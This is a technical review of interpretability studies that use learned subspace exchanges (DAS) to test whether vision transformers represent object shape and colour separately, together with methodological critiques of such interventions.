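Lepori and colleagues call the shape and colour subspaces "independent", but they do not report how much the two overlap. They trained the two rotations separately, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular.

To see why overlap matters, suppose that colour lies along a direction u and shape along a direction v, both of length one. A colour exchange moves the patch vector by some amount a along u. This also changes its shape coordinate by

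a (u · v) = a cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If they are perpendicular, the shape coordinate stays the same. If the angle is 60 degrees, it moves by half as much as the colour coordinate. As *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in neural networks, points out, exchanging a subspace leaves the complementary coordinates at that layer unchanged. This protects shape completely only if the shape subspace lies entirely within those other coordinates.

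For subspaces with several dimensions, let the columns of U₁ be an orthonormal basis for the colour subspace and the columns of U₂ an orthonormal basis for the shape subspace. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces, so they are all zero if the subspaces are perpendicular. Researchers could calculate these singular values from the trained rotations and masks. They could also train one rotation with a separate block of coordinates for each attribute, which would force the subspaces to be perpendicular.

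In this experiment, the shape and colour subspaces count as independent if exchanging one makes the network answer as if only that attribute had changed. Overlapping subspaces could pass this test if exchanging colour also changed shape, but too little to affect the later comparison.

### How attention changes across the layers

To explain why exchanges work early and fail later, Lepori and colleagues scored every attention head by the share of attention that goes from an object's patches to patches outside that object, excluding the class token. They took the larger of the objects' shares in each image and averaged it over 1,000 images. A head scores near 0 if this attention stays mostly within each object and near 1 if it goes mostly to the rest of the image.

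Heads of the first kind dominate the first half of the CLIP encoder, until heads that work across the image replace them at around layer 6. The researchers call the two parts the perceptual stage and the relational stage. They also measured where attention from the objects goes at each layer, using the head with the highest share. The table shows the layer where each type of attention peaks.

| Encoder and task | Within an object | Between the objects of a pair | Between pairs | To the background |
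|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, discrimination | 3 | 6 | Not applicable | 10 |
| CLIP, RMTS | 3 | 5 | After layer 5 | Last of the four |
| DINOv2, discrimination | 3 | After layer 3 | Not applicable | Last of the three |
| DINOv2, RMTS | 3 | 8 | Final layer | Fairly high throughout |

The DINOv2 rows leave out layer 0, where all types of attention spike. The researchers suspect the spike comes from resizing the position embeddings, since DINOv2 was pretrained on images of 518 by 518 pixels.

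Four randomly chosen CLIP heads illustrate the sequence on a single discrimination image. A head in layer 1 links patches from left to right within each object, and one in layer 5 links every patch of an object to all the other patches in that object. A head in layer 6 links the two objects, and one in layer 10 involves both object and background patches.

This order may explain why late exchanges fail. At layer 3, most attention is still within each object, so a change from orange to brown can affect the later comparison. Some layers later, the brown object's patches may already hold information about the orange object. Changing the orange object's patches would then fail because it leaves the vectors that record the mismatch unchanged.

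The timing does not match perfectly. In the discrimination task, attention between the objects peaks at layer 6, one layer after the exchanges stop working. But this attention rises steadily through the earlier layers, so part of the comparison may be complete by layer 5.

Attention from the objects to the background begins to rise at around layer 4, and after layer 6 it accounts for nearly all the attention that leaves the object patches. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the processing may have moved to background patches, which the network uses as "registers", or storage. The attention weights are only indirect evidence for this. *Objects as Addresses* (2026), a study of how attention heads distinguish objects, explains that a patch's query determines where that patch reads. Strong attention from an object to the background therefore means that the object's patches are reading from the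 background. The background patches would have to attend to the object for information to be copied into them.

Exchanging the background patches themselves would be a more direct test. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used such exchanges in a different kind of model and found that information about the order of two squares was spread across background patches.

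### Differences between encoders

The other encoders separated shape and colour less well than CLIP and DINOv2. The table lists their accuracy on test images alongside the attention pattern. All the encoders have 16-pixel patches except DINOv2, which has 14-pixel patches.

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Discrimination | RMTS | Two attention stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | Clear |
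| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | Present, less clean |
| ImageNet classification | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | Loose |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | Absent |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | Absent |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | Absent in discrimination |

MAE shows that a network can do well on discrimination without cleanly separating shape and colour. Its accuracy is only 1.3 percentage points below CLIP's, but exchanges worked less well on it, and its attention showed no clear change from processing within objects to comparing them. It must solve most of the images in some other way, or with representations that a rotation cannot separate as cleanly.

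The network without pretraining started from random weights and learned only from the 6,400 task images. Almost none of its heads worked mainly within objects. Its weak DAS results are harder to interpret because it gets about a fifth of the discrimination images wrong. A network with this many errors will often depart from the algorithm's predictions whether or not it separates shape from colour. Still, the contrast with CLIP suggests that the separation does not come from fine-tuning alone, since both networks trained on the same task.

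Lepori and colleagues suspect that the scale of pretraining matters more than its objective. CLIP and DINOv2 have very different objectives, but both were trained on more than 100 million images and both show the two stages. DINO and MAE also have different objectives, but both were trained on 1.28 million images and neither shows the stages. Even the most similar pair, DINO and DINOv2, differ in other ways besides scale, including their objectives and patch sizes. A better test would be to train one model design with the same objective on datasets of several sizes.

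### Photorealistic images

The coloured shapes are flat and fit neatly into the patch grid. To see whether the networks could handle less artificial images, Lepori and colleagues made 1,024 pictures with the 3D modelling program Blender. Each shows two objects on a table in a sunlit room. The 16 object models vary in shape, texture and colour, and the pictures vary in camera angle, rotation and background. One object may partly hide the other. The networks had trained only on the flat shapes and received no further training.

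CLIP answered correctly on 93.9% of these images. DINOv2 scored 48.0%, and the other networks scored between 49.9% and 53.0%. Guessing would give 50%. DINOv2 had been slightly more accurate than CLIP on the flat shapes, and its shape and colour subspaces had also passed the exchange test there. Passing that test evidently does not guarantee that a network's comparison will work on realistic objects.

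The researchers repeated the attention analysis on these pictures. CLIP's attention within objects again peaked at layer 3, its attention between objects at layer 6, and its attention to the background at layer 10. Attention to the background was higher than before in the early layers, probably because these backgrounds are detailed rather than plain white. DINOv2 also showed two stages, although its answers were no better than guesses, so a network can show this order of attention and still fail the task.

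Lepori and colleagues report no DAS results for the photorealistic images, so the evidence for separate shape and colour subspaces comes only from the flat shapes. Extending the search to photorealistic images would require pairs that differ in a single attribute. The researchers would also have to decide which patches to exchange when an object crosses patch boundaries or is partly hidden by another.

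### Newer encoders

The encoders in these experiments date from 2020 to 2023. No published study seems to have repeated the shape and colour exchanges on newer encoders such as DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, or SigLIP 2, which learns from images and text as CLIP does.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses trained probes to test how 25 models, including newer encoders such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, distinguish a figure from its background. For many of the models, the probes remained accurate when the images' textures were randomly replaced, which suggests that these models represent shape cues that do not depend on surface appearance. This is related to the separation of shape from colour, but the evidence comes only from probes. An exchange test on DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 would first require fine-tuning the model on a task such as discrimination.

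## Patch size and objects that cover several patches

The number of patches an object covers affects what a successful exchange shows. If a small object fits inside one 32-pixel patch, a single vector contains the whole object from the start. With smaller patches, the same object covers several, so each vector starts with only a fragment and the network has to combine the fragments to represent the object as a unit. Lepori and colleagues ran exchanges in both situations. For objects that cover four patches, they also shuffled the source object's patches while training the search, to favour information about the whole object rather than one part.

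### Fitting the objects to the grid

Methods for intervening on language models usually assume that each position holds a meaningful unit, such as a word. Lepori and colleagues aligned their objects with the patch grid to use these methods on images. For the encoders with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches, objects are about 28 pixels wide, so each fits inside one 32-pixel patch or a two-by-two block of 16-pixel patches. For DINOv2, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, the researchers shrank the objects to about 21 pixels to fit a two-by-two block 28 pixels wide.

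They then moved each object by a random amount within its patch or block. A 28-pixel object has about 4 pixels to spare in each direction and a 21-pixel object about 7. Like the noisy colours, this jitter makes it harder to match two objects pixel by pixel.

Jitter also changes how much of an object each patch contains. The fourth column of the table follows from the sizes of the objects and patches.

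| Encoder | Object width (pixels) | Patches per object | Object width inside one patch (pixels) | Discrimination accuracy | RMTS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 28 | 1 | 28 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 28 | 4 | 12 to 16 | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 21 | 4 | 7 to 14 | 99.5% | 98.2% |

When DINOv2's patches divide the 21 by 21 pixel square around the object most unevenly, one patch contains a 7 by 7 pixel corner, or a ninth of the square's area. For CLIP with 16-pixel patches, the smallest share is about 18%.

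### One patch per object

With 32-pixel patches, the network's first step combines all of an object's pixels into one vector. An exchange can still test whether the network separates shape from colour, but it cannot distinguish an object representation from a patch representation, because each object occupies a single patch. A network that encoded the contents of every patch and never grouped patches into objects could pass the test.

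In the CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, attention within objects and attention between the objects of a pair each peak at the same layers as they do in the encoder with 16-pixel patches. But when an object has only one patch, attention within the object is just that patch attending to itself, which cannot bring in information about other parts of the object.

The measure also counts a patch's attention to itself when objects cover four patches, so the early peak in attention within objects is weak evidence that the network is assembling an object from its parts at that point. The layer 5 head that links each patch of an object to all the others is better evidence, although that evidence comes from one example image.

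### The four-patch exchange

Lepori and colleagues carried out each training exchange between four-patch objects as follows:

1. Run the network on the source image and record the vectors at the source object's four patches.
2. Put these four vectors in a random order.
3. Pair each of them with one of the base object's four patches.
4. Exchange the chosen subspace within each pair, using the same rotation and mask every time.
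5. Run the remaining layers and update the rotation and mask according to the network's answer.

If U contains the directions of the subspace and π is the random order, the new vector at the base object's patch i is

hᵢ* = hᵢ(b) + U Uᵀ ( h_π(i)(s) − hᵢ(b) ),  for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

The top right patch of the base object may therefore receive information from the bottom left patch of the source object. If all 24 possible orders of the four patches are equally likely, one exchange in 24 keeps every patch in its place, and a given patch receives information from a different position three times out of four.

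If each patch of a cross encodes only its own part of the outline, shuffling could put the lower left part in the top right patch of the base object. If the later layers take position into account, they would then receive a jumbled outline, and the exchange would probably fail. If every patch encoded "cross" in the same way, the order would not matter. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the exchange should succeed only if all four patches contain a separable representation of the whole object.

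Sharing the rotation adds to the difficulty because the search has to find directions that work at all four positions. With a separate rotation for each position, it could find four different codes for the same attribute.

### How an exchange could succeed without whole objects

The intervention can succeed only if the source patches are interchangeable, at least in their effect on the network's answer, but this does not show that each patch represents the whole object. The alternative explanations below come from reasoning about the design, and Lepori and colleagues did not test them.

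Colour is the simplest case because every patch of a red star already contains red. Moving "red" from the bottom left to the top right changes little, so a successful colour exchange provides almost no evidence that the network has combined the parts of the object.

Shape is a stronger test because each patch contains a different part of the outline. Even so, the later layers might ignore the order of the parts. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄ be the outline information in the four patches. An attention head that gives them equal weight computes

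(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄) / 4

This average stays the same whatever order the patches are in. A network could compare two objects by their averages, and shuffling the patches would not change its answer. The information about the whole shape would then exist only in the average, while each of the object's patches would still hold only part of it.

One part may also be enough to identify the shape. The network has only 16 shapes to tell apart, and a patch that contains a quarter of an outline may rule out the other 15. Each patch's vector could then encode "cross" without using information from the other patches. This would count as a whole-object representation, but the network would have inferred the shape from only one part of it.

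Researchers could train a classifier on single patches cut from the images to check whether one patch is enough to identify a shape. If the classifier identified the shapes reliably, they would need harder stimuli, such as shapes that are identical in three quarters and differ only in the fourth. A patch in one of the identical quarters could then encode the right shape only if attention had brought information from the quarter that differs.

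### Testing with the patches in matching positions

Lepori and colleagues shuffled the patches only during training. In the test, each patch of the base object received its information from the patch at the same position in the source object. The accuracies they report therefore do not directly measure whether the exchange tolerates shuffling.

Training on shuffled patches does not guarantee this tolerance. The search returns the best subspace it finds, even if many of the shuffled exchanges fail. A subspace that encodes parts of the outline could therefore do poorly in training but well in the test, where each part is put in the right place. Test accuracy on shuffled patches would show whether this had happened.

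A further test could copy the information from one source patch to all four positions. The table shows what three hypotheses about shape predict. Lepori and colleagues report results only for matching positions.

| Arrangement in the test | Every patch encodes the whole shape | Patches encode parts, and later layers use their positions | Patches encode parts, and later layers ignore their positions |
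|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Shuffled | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| One source patch copied to all four | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Researchers could run these tests without new training by reusing the existing rotations, masks and test pairs. They would have to report shape and colour separately, because colour should pass all three tests even if each patch encodes only its own pixels.

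Another experiment in the paper comes close to the copying test. Lepori and colleagues inserted artificial values into the shape or colour subspace of both objects to see whether the network could compare attributes it had never encountered. They computed some of these values separately for each of the four patches, as sums or averages of values from real objects. For the others, they copied a single random vector to all four patches. The sums worked best, followed by the averages. Random vectors that imitated the distribution of real values had limited success, and purely random ones had none.

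This result is inconclusive because the copied vectors were also the least realistic. They may have failed because a real object never produces such vectors, rather than because all four patches received the same one. Copying the vector from a real source patch would avoid this problem.

### Comparing the three patch sizes

The two CLIP encoders give the cleanest comparison because they share a pretraining objective and dataset. Their task accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. Attention within objects stays high for longer with 32-pixel patches, but adding a direction for "same" or "different" to a pair of objects has broadly similar effects in both encoders.

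The effect of patch size on the shape and colour exchanges is hard to judge without the exact accuracies at each layer. Even if the accuracies were similar, the tests would differ, because the exchange changes a single vector that contained the whole object from the start in one encoder, but four vectors that began with fragments in the other.

DINOv2 also passed the four-patch test, so the result does not depend on CLIP's training with captions. But the two models differ in pretraining and patch size, and they were tested on objects of different sizes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of patch size.

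Keeping one encoder and changing the size of the objects would isolate the effect better. With 16-pixel patches, for example, objects could fill one, four or sixteen patches. Very small objects might be harder to recognise, so researchers would have to check that the network still solved the task at each size.

### Aligned and unaligned objects

Before the exchange experiments, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues tested whether aligning objects with the patch grid makes the task easier (*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, 2023). They expected it would, because the grid would already separate the objects for the network. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to judge whether two photographed objects were identical. Each photograph was 64 pixels wide and appeared on a white background.

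In the aligned condition, each 64-pixel object filled exactly 16 patches of a ViT-B/16 or four patches of a ViT-B/32. In the unaligned condition, objects could appear anywhere, so each one usually touched 25 patches of the ViT-B/16 or nine of the ViT-B/32, many of which also contained background.

The researchers used 6,400 training images in each condition. They tested the networks on new photographed objects and on a different set of textured, coloured shapes. For comparison, they included two ResNets, convolutional networks that do not divide the image into patches.

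| Network | New photographs, aligned | New photographs, unaligned | Coloured shapes, aligned | Coloured shapes, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 100% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 82.4% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.9% | 66.9% | 53.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.2% | 88.6% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

Alignment made no real difference to the vision transformers on new photographs, where they were already close to perfect. On the coloured shapes, the networks trained on unaligned objects did better. Tartaglini and colleagues think this is because the unaligned images were more varied. Aligned objects had nine possible places, which gives 36 arrangements for two identical objects, compared with about 100 million without alignment.

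The ResNet results support this explanation, because those models also improved on the coloured shapes, by 2.0 and 3.9 percentage points, although they don't divide images into patches. The vision transformers gained more, 5.4 points for the ViT-B/16 and 14.5 for the ViT-B/32, so variety may not fully explain their improvement. Tartaglini and colleagues describe the experiment as an early exploratory result.

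Vision transformers evidently do not need aligned objects to make accurate same-different judgements. This experiment did not examine their internal vectors, so it does not show whether they represent unaligned objects the same way as aligned ones.

### Split, shared and large objects

No published study seems to have looked for separate shape and colour subspaces when objects cross patch borders, share a patch or cover dozens of patches. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that each of these cases could change the result.

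The position of the patch grid affects how well a network can label an image. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran frozen encoders on four versions of each image, with the grid shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically, in both directions or not at all, and averaged the outputs. The task was to label every pixel, and the score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. On a standard set of photographs, averaging raised the score from 43.8 to 45.2 for DINOv2 and from 48.8 to 49.6 for DINOv3. Some of this gain probably comes from averaging itself, because on street scenes, averaging over four ordinary image shifts improved DINOv3's score by 0.32 points, compared with 0.63 for the four grid positions.

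Text recognition can depend more heavily on the grid. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) reports that moderately dense text could become unreadable for a vision-language model when the grid split characters across patches. Shifting the text 2 pixels at a time restored recognition once the text reached a suitable position. A shape exchange might likewise fail because of where the grid splits the object, so researchers would need to test the same object at several offsets.

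In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used grids of coloured cells to study split and shared patches. They froze the vision encoders of two vision-language models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained probes to predict the colour of each cell. Each encoder divided the image into 32 by 32 patches. With three colours, guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

| Grid of cells | Cells per patch | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
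|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | 2.25 | 98.8% | 72.3% |
| 64 × 64 | 4 | 69.3% | 54.8% |

Near the 64 by 64 size, the probes were most accurate on cells inside a patch, less accurate on cells that touched a patch border, and least accurate on cells that a border split. Probe accuracy could differ between grids of almost the same density because their cells lined up differently with the patches.

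Part of the decline may come from the probe. It interpolates the map of patch vectors to the size of the cell grid, then applies the same classifier to every cell. When four cells share a patch, the classifier has to distinguish them using slightly different mixtures of neighbouring vectors. The patch may contain more information about the four colours than this probe can extract.

Shared patches would also complicate an exchange. If a patch contains the edge of a red star and the edge of a blue cross, replacing the patch's colour subspace could recolour both objects. Changing the star alone would require the network to encode which colour belongs to which object, and the exchange to replace only the part of that code for the star.

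In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) trained probes to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. For pairs that did, accuracy fell from 97.5% on objects of two to four patches to 61.6% on objects of 64 or more, mainly because large objects contain patches that are far apart. The centres of patches in a two-by-two block are at most about 1.4 patch widths apart, so the four-patch exchange tests the easiest case for spreading information across an object. An exchange might still succeed on a large object, because Singal measured only what a probe can read.

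Researchers who exchange patches in less controlled images also have to decide which patches to include. For plotted dots, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the smallest set of rows and columns that contains the dots in both images, and exchanges vectors at the same positions. This includes all of each dot but also transfers some background. *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces the vectors of all the patches in a box around an object, to test which statistics of the set determine whether a vision-language model reports a concept. The same approach could help distinguish a shape code that every patch repeats from one that exists only across the set.

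Even a correctly chosen set of patches may hold information about more than the object, or lack some of the information the model uses about it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in a vision transformer trained to count objects, one object's middle-layer vector also carried the count for the whole image. Moving that vector from an image with two objects to an image with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In contrast, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* found that exchanging only the patches of two squares did not reliably change the model's answer about their order.

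When the base and source objects differ in size, their patches have no obvious one-to-one match. Researchers could adapt the shuffling procedure by drawing a random source patch for each base position. This works if every patch of an object encodes the whole shape in the same form, because any source patch can then replace any base patch. They could then compare patches from the middle of the object with patches at its edge, and nearby patches with distant ones, to find out how far across a large object the shape information extends.

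## When a successful search proves less than it seems

The four-patch exchange could succeed without whole-object representations, for reasons specific to images. Other objections apply to any method that learns what to exchange, and most of the debate about them has concerned language models. A learned exchange can act through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, or create internal states that no input produces. A flexible enough search can also make a network appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't implement. When accuracy is well below 100%, the average doesn't show for which inputs the algorithm describes the network.

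### A direction that activates an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that exchanging a direction can change the answer as predicted even if the network's normal computation does not use that direction. Such a direction combines a part that varies with the attribute but has no effect on later layers, and a *dormant* part that could affect the output but has about the same value for every input. Exchanging either part alone does not change the answer. Exchanging the combined direction does, because the difference in the first part also moves the vector along the dormant part, which then affects the output.

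Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output ignores h₁, h₂ is dormant because it is always zero, and h₃ carries the number to the output. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Now exchange the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The base's coordinate along v is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, so the exchange adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0):

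h* = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

| Exchange | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| v, the mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Exchanging v has the same effect on the output as exchanging h₃, so a search based only on outputs cannot distinguish between them.

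Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model's task is to complete a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then says that John gave something to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". The variable is whether the repeated name, here John, was introduced first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this variable inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on later layers.

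The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each exchange removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Exchange | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part of the vector that later layers do not use, and exchanging the whole vector does not reproduce the effect. In the residual stream, all three exchanges work. Every part of the residual stream is used by some later component, so the researchers instead removed the part not used by three attention heads known to matter for this task.

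Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so what the MLP had learned cannot explain the effect. They expect to find such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these cases. They point out that the toy network can be described as computing x − x + x, where the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. Exchanging v changes only the first contribution, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, v is a real pathway whose effect normally cancels, and the exchange reveals a fact about the network.

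Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network. In GPT-2, they think exact cancellation is the less likely explanation, partly because random weights produce the same effect.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a poor test because it can reject a good direction. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging this part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But this shortened direction has a length of 0.45, while DAS uses directions of length one. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse.

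Even so, the test cannot distinguish h₃ from v in this network. The corresponding outputs for v are 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. Removing the part of h₃ or v that doesn't affect the output leaves that same direction in both cases. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

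Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the experiments. Exchanging the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the preference, even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues consider partial effects important because several components often share a task, and three that each removed about half the preference could together change the answer.

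In a second experiment, exchanges in a larger GPT-2 model did change answers, for example about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that each search used a single pair of facts for training and testing. Such a search can learn just to insert the source's answer, and what it finds may not work for any other fact.

Lepori and colleagues' discrimination experiment avoids both problems, because they tested each search on new images and inserting the source's answer would always fail.

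### Whether the residual stream protects the vision result

Lepori and colleagues answer this objection by noting that they intervened on the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Information at a given position can bypass an MLP but not the residual stream, so a search inside an MLP may find an effect where the network normally does nothing relevant.

For images, the protection weakens from layer to layer as attention copies information about an object to other positions, so the residual stream at the object's patches is no longer the only route to the answer. The protection is strongest in the early layers, where the shape and colour exchanges succeeded.

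But intervening at a bottleneck does not ensure that the search finds the direction the network uses. All the information in the toy network passes through its three hidden values, yet exchanging v still works. A pretrained encoder may likewise retain colour information that it doesn't use to compare objects, and a rotation could combine that information with a dormant direction.

Exchanging whole vectors would help check for this. If the source object has the same shape as the orange object but is brown, replacing the orange object's entire patch vectors with the source's should make it brown. If that fails but exchanging only the colour subspace succeeds, the subspace would be suspect.

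Researchers could also compare the colour subspace with the directions that later attention heads read. Makelov and colleagues computed the direction in GPT-2's residual stream to which the attention of the three important heads was most sensitive. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Lepori and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the exchange of whole vectors.

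### Random networks as a baseline

A search with enough freedom might find a matching subspace in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested this on the equality task, using frozen networks with random weights and chance accuracy (50%). DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large random layer contains many accidental patterns, and DAS can select those that happen to move the output in the right direction.

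Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. But their results with larger networks show that a score above chance may not reflect anything the network learned, so researchers need to know the baseline for a network of the same size.

It is unclear where a vision transformer falls on this scale. A ViT-B/16's patch vectors have no more entries than the lists of colour values they start from, but the objects vary mainly in shape, colour and position, so there are far fewer independent properties to represent. Lepori and colleagues do not report running the search on an untrained vision transformer.

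Their other results are indirect evidence that freedom in choosing the rotation is not enough for a search to succeed. The same kind of search worked less well on the MAE encoder, even though that encoder has vectors of the same size and also solves the discrimination task. It also failed in the CLIP encoder's later layers, but this is weaker evidence because a search late in the network has fewer remaining layers to exploit.

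### When the map can take any form

In principle, any reversible function could replace the rotation in DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on this function, the test becomes trivial. For any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some reversible map makes every exchange between real inputs give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

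- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one unused in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map can work like a lookup table. Because each input produces a different hidden state, the map can store the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and all other information about the input in the rest. An exchange that changes the variable creates a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any hidden state, including one that gives the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

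Most of these assumptions are plausible for a vision transformer, and the CLIP encoder nearly meets the last one. However, the theorem's map can use all the values in a layer, while Lepori and colleagues exchange only the vectors at one object's patches.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, these maps came close to perfect accuracy for the algorithm with both relations in every layer, including the third, where rotations do badly. With the most complex map, the IIA exceeded 80% even on small networks with random weights.

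They also tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Non-linear maps reached nearly 100% on models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network can solve the task.

The search was repeated at different points in the training of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even though the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. A rotation's accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

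The maps could not fit everything. On the equality task, accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed at about 50%, apparently because the map was too small. On the naming task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

### Why a rotation is more informative

A rotation takes the same weighted sums of a vector's numbers for every input, and its inverse is fixed, so it cannot act as a lookup table or handle an unfamiliar combination as a special case. Many hypotheses will fail under this restriction, so a success is more informative.

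Researchers who impose this restriction assume that networks encode each variable in a linear subspace, which is known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. In the earlier network with four perpendicular codes, one each for a red star, a red cross, a blue star and a blue cross, no rotation separates colour from shape for all four objects. A non-linear map could relabel the codes as "star, red", "cross, red" and so on, after which an intervention could exchange colour perfectly. Whether this network counts as disentangled therefore depends on which maps the researchers allow.

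The theorem does not make Lepori and colleagues' success with rotations trivial, but it limits what their negative results show. Even if exchanges fail in later layers or work less well in the MAE encoder, a non-linear map may still separate shape and colour there. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

Rotations can overfit too. Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a concern in the naming task when the training sentences contained only a few names. The vision study's set of sixteen colours is also small. A stricter experiment would train the rotation on pairs involving twelve colours and test it on the other four. The network could still learn the task with all sixteen.

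### Vectors that no image produces

An exchange combines coordinates from two real inputs, but the resulting vector may resemble neither. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's hidden states fill a disc of radius r around zero, with the base at (0, r) and the source at (r, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The paper also reports measurements of such divergence in practice for three kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS on a language model.

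Some divergence is harmless. Exchanging h₃ in the toy network produces the hidden values (1, 0, 5), although h₁ and h₃ are equal for every real input. This doesn't matter because the output ignores h₁. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers respond only to a value's sign and the exchange leaves that sign unchanged.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural value does harm depends on the claim researchers are making. A value that does not affect the final answer may still mislead researchers who want to know what happens in an intermediate layer.

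One example of harmful divergence is a small network with three units that each output zero unless their input is positive. The network answers A if their outputs sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. The intervention adds the average difference between A states and B states to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
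| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both B states now give the predicted answer, A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Moving the altered state to the nearest point on the line between the two A states reduces the sum to zero, and the answer is no longer A. The successful intervention therefore reveals little about how the network normally recognises A.

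An altered state can also give the right answer in one context and a wrong one in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a value that represents the context. After the intervention, the first B state gives A when the context value is 0.5 but C when it is 0.9. Without the intervention, neither context value would produce C.

In the vision experiment, an exchange meant to turn an orange object brown would pass the test even if the altered vector matched several colours. Researchers could place the altered object beside an object of each of the sixteen colours in turn and check that the network outputs "same" only for brown.

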